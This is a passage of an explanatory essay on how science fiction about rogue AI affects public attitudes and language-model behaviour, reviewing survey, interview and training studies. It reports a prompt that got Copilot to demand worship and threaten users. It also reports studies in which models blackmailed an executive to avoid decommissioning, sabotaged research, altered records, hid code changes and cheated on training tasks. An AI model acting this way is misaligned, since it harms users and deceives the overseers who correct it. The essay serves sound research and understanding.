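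Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so the experiment can show that a text changed their answers. But the whole task took 38 minutes on average, so it cannot show whether the change lasted until the next day. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and nobody presented the other side of the argument, as a news program or a friend might. The warnings were also nonfiction, so the results show that arguments can shift expectations, but not whether stories can.

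Interviews better show how people use stories when they think about what will happen. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, analyzed interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none in scientific or technical programs. Interviewers spoke to 30 of them between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and to the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They first asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they actually expected.

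Few students saw films as predictions. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, and six dismissed it as entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated real problems. One student said the films all have some truth in them but "they are terribly amplified."

Students who thought that something like the films might happen usually placed it 100 to 200 years away. Many researchers who worry about AI give much shorter forecasts, of years or decades. Vicsek and Pinter cite psychological research that found distant threats motivate people less than near ones, so a student may agree that AI could escape control and still see no reason to support a law about it now.

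A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they came to think better of AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. An average could hide this effect. If a film made ten people more worried and ten others less worried by the same amount, the average level of worry among all twenty would stay the same.

Direct experience had become more important by the second round of interviews. In 2021 and 2022, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, and often assumed that AI would not produce real art in the foreseeable future. By late 2024 that assumption had largely disappeared, and students talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some took ChatGPT as reassurance that the films exaggerated, while others thought its fluency made the films more believable. Because the two rounds involved different people and much else changed in those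 three years, the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to ChatGPT.

### What people can imagine

In these interviews, fiction's influence showed most clearly in what students could picture. Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted, although only 15 said they liked it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves.

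Many students described a bad future just by naming a work of fiction. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to know what that meant. Others described cities in flames, a war between humans and robots, or a machine dictatorship. Their descriptions of good futures were usually short and vague. The most common theme was that life would become easier. Students hoped for better health care and more safety, or described robots that did the dishes. Much of what they described was a slightly improved present, with smarter homes and better vacuum cleaners.

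Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap, meaning that people can picture bad futures with AI in far more detail than good ones. They attribute it to a shortage of examples to draw on. Students can borrow a plot, characters and a setting for a disaster from dozens of films, but hardly any films offer these for a good outcome. The few positive examples that students mentioned came from *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*, and *Elysium* is set on a ruined Earth from which the rich have moved into orbit. No student mentioned Asimov's benevolent computers.

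The gap also affects which bad futures people discuss. The students mostly described disasters involving conscious machines and the collapse of civilization. They said less about biased software and other harms closer to the present, especially before ChatGPT. At least one student, however, described something like gradual disempowerment. She feared that machines would do everything and people would no longer be useful, and compared this to *WALL-E* (2008), an animated film in which robots look after idle humans on a spaceship. The film is far better known than Forster's "The Machine Stops," which depicts a similar future.

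It is less certain that science fiction is what makes bad futures easier to describe than good ones. Interviews can show which examples people reach for, but not what they would have imagined without them, and everyone in Budapest has grown up with the same films. Disasters may be easier to describe than contentment because they involve events. One student said that a negative vision offers more potential for drama than one in which everybody is happy. If so, writers have the same difficulty as students, which partly explains the shortage of hopeful films. Researchers could test this by asking people to imagine good and bad futures for a subject that has inspired few films, such as plumbing or pensions. If the bad futures were easier to describe by the same margin, science fiction would not be the main cause.

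An older experiment supports the view that a film can give people a mental picture they lacked. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two complete films. In *Robot and Frank* (2012), a service robot looks after an aging jewel thief who is losing his memory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012) follows journalists who interview a man with a time machine, and has no robots. The researchers questioned the students right after the film and again about two weeks later.

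The students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a humanlike care robot might do, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale right after the film and 0.97 points higher two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use such a robot themselves or for a relative. The two groups differed by only 0.16 points on that question, which could easily be chance.

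Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robot tended to feel that it fitted their own values, and those students were more willing to use one. But the study randomly assigned only the films, so the links between clarity, values and willingness are correlations among the students' answers. The causation could run the other way, since people who already like robots may find it easier to describe what robots are for.

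The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect on willingness. A common rule of thumb is that comparing two groups requires about 16/d² people in each, where d is the difference that the researchers hope to detect, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance between one person's answer and the average). This gives them about an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference. With 28 people in each group,

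d = √(16/28) ≈ 0.76

so the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, such as the one on clarity. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which would matter a great deal in a whole population, would usually have gone unnoticed.

The picture students got from the friendly robot lasted at least two weeks, so it may be possible to reduce the imagination gap. Some of the Budapest students wanted to reduce it. "We should have positive utopias as well," said one, who worried that people would otherwise keep adapting to whatever technology arrived. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They warn that such visions can serve the interests of technology companies and wealthy countries, and that they will change little if they stay in expert workshops. They did not test in their interviews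 whether people who can picture a good future do more to bring it about.

### Which policies people support

The best-known experiment on fiction and AI policy concerns autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young published it in 2018 and summarized it on Good Authority, a political science website for general readers. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and the results confirmed Carpenter's earlier finding about the "killer robots" label.

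Young and Carpenter also asked everyone which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half of the sample answered this before the questions about weapons and half answered it afterwards. This tested for priming, which here means that a reminder of films such as *The Terminator* makes people more opposed to autonomous weapons. Across the whole sample, people who answered the film question first were no more opposed than those who answered it afterwards.

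The result was different only for the most devoted viewers, who had seen a great many of the films. They opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and even more so if they were asked about films first. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

The order of the questions was random, so the reminder probably did cause devoted viewers' stronger opposition, although this finding rests on a small part of the sample. The evidence that years of watching science fiction increase opposition is weaker, because fans chose to watch it. They may differ from other people in age, politics or interest in technology, and any of these could explain why they oppose the weapons more.

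The lack of an effect on everyone else may mean that films have had no influence on most people's opinions. It may also mean that the influence is so widespread that a reminder adds nothing, as the example of the student who had never seen *The Terminator* would suggest. Priming can show whether a reminder of a film changes an answer, but not how decades of such films have affected a whole population, because no comparable group of Americans grew up without them.

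Watching science fiction sometimes goes with support for a technology. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more of it were more supportive of two technologies that do not exist: uploading human minds to computers, and altering other planets so that people can live on them. Each step up a four-step scale of viewing went with 0.31 more points of support for mind uploading on a five-point scale, so the most frequent viewers were about 0.9 points more supportive than people who rarely or never watched. This difference was about half as large for altering planets.

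Film and television have often shown mind uploading as a nightmare, as in several *Black Mirror* episodes about copied minds in captivity. A frightening story can apparently coexist with enthusiasm for the technology in it, or even encourage that enthusiasm by making the technology seem possible. But this survey measured viewing and attitudes at the same time, so even after accounting for age, gender, income, religion and politics, the researchers could not tell whether science fiction made people enthusiastic or whether enthusiasts chose to watch it. Support was more strongly linked to following science and technology news than to watching science fiction, which fits the idea that some people simply like new technology.

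It makes sense that fans would welcome mind uploading and oppose autonomous weapons, since the two are very different. Still, the contrast counts against the idea that science fiction makes its audience generally hostile to technology or generally keen on regulation. Researchers who ask only about "science fiction" also group *Star Trek*, *The Terminator* and *WALL-E* together, although these probably affect opinions about AI in different ways.

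Many people want companies to be careful with new technology even though they are not afraid of AI. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 82 percent thought it very or extremely important that large technology companies weigh the pros and cons before releasing new technologies, more than three times the share who gave a worried answer about AI. The question was easy to agree with, since it mentioned no downside such as delay, but the difference makes it hard to argue that people want careful companies mainly because films have scared them.

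Fiction may have a larger effect on which actions people consider justified. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories, none of them about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, particularly violence. The experiments found no evidence that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, though many critics of the genre would have predicted such effects.

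Most stories about machine gods have a tyrant, a frightened population and a few rebels who are right to use sabotage. If these stories have the same effect, they might do more to make an attack on a data center seem heroic than to increase support for licensing rules. That is a guess, because the experiments did not involve machines, and a reader who sides with Forbin against Colossus knows that Colossus has already destroyed a city. Surveys about fear and regulation would miss such an effect.

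### Godhood and infrastructure

The two most distinctive parts of the machine-god story are that the machine calls itself a god and that it controls something people need to survive. None of these studies varied either one while keeping the rest of the story the same. They concern AI, robots or science fiction in general, so they cannot show whether a figure like SHODAN affects people differently from an ordinary killer robot.

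Some studies come close to one of the two. The warnings in the experiment by Hou and colleagues mentioned control of infrastructure as one way an AI system might seek power. But participants also read about blackmail, false information and offensive chatbots, as well as a comparison with nuclear weapons, so there is no way to know which passage changed their minds. The machine dictatorship in the Budapest interviews and the Australian's robot overlords are close to a demand for submission, though a machine could be a dictator without being a god.

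A suitable experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could write one short story in four versions. The computer would control a city's water supply in two versions and could only send messages in the other two. Within each pair, one computer would call itself a god and the other would make the same demands in plain language. Each participant would read one randomly assigned version, answer questions about fear, expectations and policy, and answer them again a month later.

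By the rule of thumb above, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 400 people on each side of a comparison. Each version of the story either includes or lacks the claim to godhood, and the same is true of control over the water supply, so every reader would count in both comparisons. A total of 800 people would be enough to test both elements, which is fewer than took part in the experiment on human-like wording. Testing whether the claim to godhood matters more when the machine also controls the water would take about 3,200 people, because it requires comparing one difference with another.

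The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. Control of the water supply would probably increase worry, since readers know they depend on it. The claim to godhood could make the danger more memorable, or it could make the story seem silly and lower people's estimate of the risk. Campaigners who borrow the image of a machine god and critics who blame it for public fear both assume it has an effect that none of these studies tested.

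## What language models learn from stories about rogue AI

In February 2024 Microsoft's chatbot Copilot told several people that they had to worship it. Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI* reproduces the short message they had used to prompt this. The user asks to keep calling the chatbot Copilot, dislikes its new name, SupremacyAGI, and objects to being legally required to answer its questions and worship it. The user says they would feel more comfortable "as equals and friends."

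The message supplied the name, the law and the worship, and Copilot added the threats. It told one user that it was "your superior and your master." When the user refused to worship it, Copilot cited a "Supremacy Act of 2024," claimed it could get into all the user's devices, and threatened to send an army of drones, robots and cyborgs. Its threatened penalties for disobedience included prison and a brain implant to control the user's thoughts. Thalen's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’* quotes a gentler reply, in which Copilot called itself the most intelligent and powerful being in the universe and added, "I love you and want you to be happy."

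Copilot therefore produced all three parts of the machine-god story within a few replies, but it had no army and its leverage was imaginary. One user noticed that it simply ended the conversation when users resisted too openly.

Microsoft called the replies "an exploit, not a feature" and said it had added precautions. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) quotes a fuller statement, in which the company blamed a small number of prompts that people had written to get around its safety systems. That explanation fits the SupremacyAGI message, which rests on a false premise and took at least one person a few tries to get working. It is less consistent with a conversation from the same week, in which Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked Copilot whether he should "end it all" and it eventually replied that maybe he had nothing to live for.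 Fraser said he had done nothing sneaky.

A model trained on many stories about machine dictators could plausibly continue such a story when a prompt gives it a name and a law. However, nobody has traced Copilot's replies to particular texts, and testing the general idea requires experiments on how models learn.

### From a story to an action

Fiction could affect a model's behavior in four steps. First, pretraining text includes many stories about AIs that turn on people. Second, by learning to predict this text, the model learns what an AI character tends to do next, for example when someone threatens to switch it off. Third, the model is given a test or a real task that resembles the opening of such a story. Fourth, the model's later training as an assistant doesn't cover that kind of situation, so the model acts like the AI characters in the stories.

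Some invented figures show how the last two steps work together. Suppose that a model acts like a rogue AI from fiction with probability w, and otherwise acts like a good assistant. The rogue character resorts to blackmail with probability a, and the assistant with probability b. The chance of blackmail is then

wa + (1 − w)b

Suppose a model can act as one of two characters: a rogue AI that resorts to blackmail 90 percent of the time, or a good assistant that does so 2 percent of the time. If training has reduced the chance of the rogue character to 1 percent in ordinary chats, the chance of blackmail there is about 3 percent. If a task involving e-mail and a shutdown threat raises the chance of the rogue character to 30 percent, the same model has about a 28 percent chance of blackmail. Developers can make the rogue character less likely to appear by training the model to remain a good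 assistant in more kinds of situations. They can also make that character less likely to resort to blackmail by changing what the model has learned to expect from AI characters. A real model may not contain two such distinct characters, but both approaches appear in the research.

Alexander Turner, who also worked on the mathematics of power-seeking, called this process "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. Nonfiction could also contribute to it, because developers train models on AI researchers' warnings about systems that deceive people and resist shutdown.

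### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic published its explanation of why its models had blackmailed a fictional executive. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), is more definite than the research. The technical post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

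The researchers mainly investigated which stage of training the problem came from. Later training might have rewarded bad behavior by accident, or the behavior might have come from pretraining and survived because later training did too little to discourage it. They concluded that the second explanation was largely right. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model did not use tools such as e-mail. Anthropic's shorter public account, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that a scaled-down version of the later training, focused on safety and run on a smaller model, reduced the misbehavior only slightly and soon stopped helping.

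Another experiment changed the AI's name in a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI was not called Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good behavior partly to the Claude character. Misbehavior was still fairly common under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of it.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of stories about rogue AI. Pretraining text also includes court reports, news and novels in which people blackmail one another. A model that had learned blackmail from human criminals might also behave worse under an unfamiliar name. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model doesn't mention any story. It reasons that it must prevent its decommissioning because that would end its ability to serve American interests. The chess robot has the same reason to guard its off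 switch. A model could have learned this reasoning from *2001*, Bostrom's papers or business e-mails, or worked it out from the goal in its instructions.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) blames later training instead. Developers reward models for complying with users, but also for being suspicious of users who might be trying to misuse them. The paper compares this conflict to HAL's contradictory orders.

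Kutasov and colleagues offer some evidence against explanations of this kind. When they continued training several models by rewarding good answers, the models' behavior kept improving. But they used only tasks aimed at preventing harm, so their result is weak evidence about the effects of the many other tasks used to make models better at coding or research. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face partly to rewards in training, so pretraining is unlikely to explain every incident.

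### Reasons and better stories

Anthropic tried the most obvious remedy by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model had a chance to misbehave and didn't. The situations were much like those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, but the average rate of misbehavior across the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

The researchers then generated new examples with instructions that encouraged the model to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The answers more often explained why the bad action was wrong. Training on the best set reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 percent.

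An even less similar set of examples worked just as well. In these, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the model itself is never tempted. The set contained only 3 million tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 85 million in the larger set of temptation examples. In the last stage of preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, a document describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that stage, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

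These examples would help wherever the misbehavior came from. Other experiments trained the model on fiction to change how it predicts AI characters will behave. In one, researchers took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, and then gave it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories.

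The largest version combined documents about the constitution with stories, and reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. About 12,000 of the stories showed AI characters keeping calm, setting boundaries and handling criticism, often with narration of their thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, according to Kutasov and colleagues, although The Next Web describes them as putting AI characters in the same kind of trap as the blackmail test.

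This is good evidence that fiction can improve a model's behavior, but weaker evidence that fiction caused the bad behavior, because good stories might improve even a model that had never been trained on bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure whether the stories need to portray emotional health or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has avoided blackmail completely in the original test. The company had trained Haiku 4.5 on situations similar to the test. The same training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Newer models may also have learned about the blackmail test from their pretraining text. To avoid this problem in their experiments,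 the researchers used models whose pretraining finished before Anthropic published the test.

A model with a perfect score on one test can still have other problems. In a follow-up on Anthropic's research blog, AI agents in simulated workplaces altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript. Opus 4.7 also took data from a real company during a security test.

### Changing the pretraining text

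The most direct way to test self-fulfilling misalignment is to change only the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 550 billion tokens of training text. One model used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1 percent of AI-written documents, which described misbehaving AIs for one model and well-behaved AIs for the other.

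The researchers then gave the models 4,174 multiple-choice questions, each with one good and one bad action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503, which tested whether the effect extended to new situations. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The last column gives results on the covered questions after the models had also been trained as assistants and told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

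| Pretraining text | Covered questions | Other questions | Covered, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The text about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents had not described. The text about misbehaving AIs made the model slightly worse on questions about situations the documents described, and no worse on the others. The ordinary model chose the bad answer 45 percent of the time, which shows at most a weak preference for good behavior, since random guessing would give 50 percent.

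Timing also mattered. When Tice and colleagues added the documents about misbehaving AIs only in a short extra round at the end of pretraining, the model chose the bad action on 74 percent of the covered questions and 68 percent of the others, rates too high to be explained by guessing. After assistant training, it still chose the bad action on 43 percent of the covered questions, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

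The model trained on such documents from the beginning ended up better than the ordinary model, at 21 percent. This result does not fit easily with the idea that stories about evil AI simply make AI evil. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may give a model a clearer idea of bad behavior, which later training can then target more easily, but they admit that they have no clear explanation for several of their results.

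The experiment also tests text about AI in general rather than fiction alone. The filter removed documents that mentioned HAL 9000, Skynet or GLaDOS, and any that mentioned OpenAI or large language models. It flagged more than 9 percent of the pretraining documents, including a news article about military ethics that described a robot for finding land mines. The added documents were a mixture of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, so the results cannot show how much the fiction contributed.

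Tice and colleagues found that stories alone did much worse than documents that explained directly how an AI should act in a dangerous situation. They tried two sets of stories. One inserted friendly AIs into old novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character. They point out that many of the words in a story go to scenery and plot, and that their small models may not have been able to apply lessons from everyday settings to dangerous ones. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because its models were more capable, or because the stories explained the characters' decisions.

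Tice and colleagues could train each version only once. Their models were too weak to work as agents, so the questions measured which action a model would choose in one step, not whether it would carry out a plan. A model that chooses the good answer might still send a threatening e-mail when acting as an agent.

### Villains without robots

A model can also start talking like a rogue AI after training on text that has nothing to do with AI. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues further trained language models on code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effects were strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter coding model. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), the misbehavior rate on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about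 20 percent, and GPT-4o began to assert that AI should enslave humans.

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on insecure code did, but not when the examples presented the code as educational, which suggests that the code's apparent purpose mattered more than its flaws.

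One explanation involves personas, the characters that a model takes on in its answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) says that training a model to secretly write insecure code pushes it toward a malicious or subversive character, because the behavior fits such a character better than it fits a competent assistant. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers identified an internal pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona." It became more active when as little as 5 percent of the training examples were incorrect. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

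In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such patterns in four openly available models. Adjusting individual patterns made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 percent of cases and returned misbehaving models almost to normal. The researchers then searched one million web documents for text associated with the patterns and repeatedly found narratives about villains, domination and harmful acts.

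This connects bad behavior to stories more directly than Anthropic's experiments do. But a model could learn about domination from fantasy novels or histories of dictators, without any stories about computers. In that case, removing stories about HAL and Skynet from the training data would leave many other sources of the same behavior. The search also finds only texts that match a pattern, and doesn't establish whether a model trained without those texts would lack the pattern.

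*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes that models with emergent misalignment acquire a general evil persona. It compares them with ordinary models that researchers had told to act evil. The models with emergent misalignment gave less evil answers as the prompts moved further from the training examples, while the models told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. A single evil character in control, like SHODAN after the hacker removes its ethics, would presumably be evil whatever the prompt. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, which would make the result more a confused mix of characters than a single villain.

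Pretraining on stories and articles about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained all four of their main models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, and every one became misaligned in this way. When a user asked what to do as ruler of the world, the model pretrained on the stories and articles about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship."

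### Filtering, adding or leaving the stories alone

Filtering out text about AI has less effect after assistant training than before it. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering lowered the rate of bad choices from 45 to 31 percent before assistant training, but only from 34 to 28 percent afterward. When the researchers added documents about well-behaved AIs, filtering made almost no difference, with final rates of 7 percent with the filter and 9 percent without it. A model trained without examples of AI misbehavior may also fail to recognize a temptation to misbehave. Tice and colleagues see a better case for filtering specific material that might help a model avoid detection, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor its reasoning.

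Adding better text looks more promising. Developers choose when a model trains on each text, so stories about good AI don't have to outnumber stories about evil AI, even if people write the latter faster than Anthropic can write the former, a concern raised in The Next Web. In one version of the experiment, documents about well-behaved AIs made up less than 0.1 percent of the training text, yet the rate of bad choices fell from 45 percent to about 1 percent before assistant training, and was about 9 percent afterwards. The models with added documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability, a modest but not negligible drop.

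Developers could also leave the pretraining text alone and rely on later training. In Anthropic's tests, training on a small set of examples of ethical advice nearly eliminated misbehavior. But this good behavior may depend on the model continuing to act as the trained assistant. Claude did worse in a scenario that gave it a different name, and the SupremacyAGI prompt worked by giving Copilot a new name and role.

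On present evidence, developers have good reason to combine better documents with training that explains why to behave well. They have little reason to ask novelists to stop writing about rogue AI. Background documents can also address a specific bad association. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and being bad eliminated the wider misbehavior.

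The same paper reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, is concerned the problem may get much worse once models regard themselves as superhuman. Pretraining text seems to be far more negative about superhuman AIs than about ordinary assistants, so a model that saw itself as superhuman would have worse examples to follow. If he is right, stories about machine gods could matter more for future models than for current ones. Tice and colleagues did not test this, because their models were far too small to have any reason to see themselves as superhuman.
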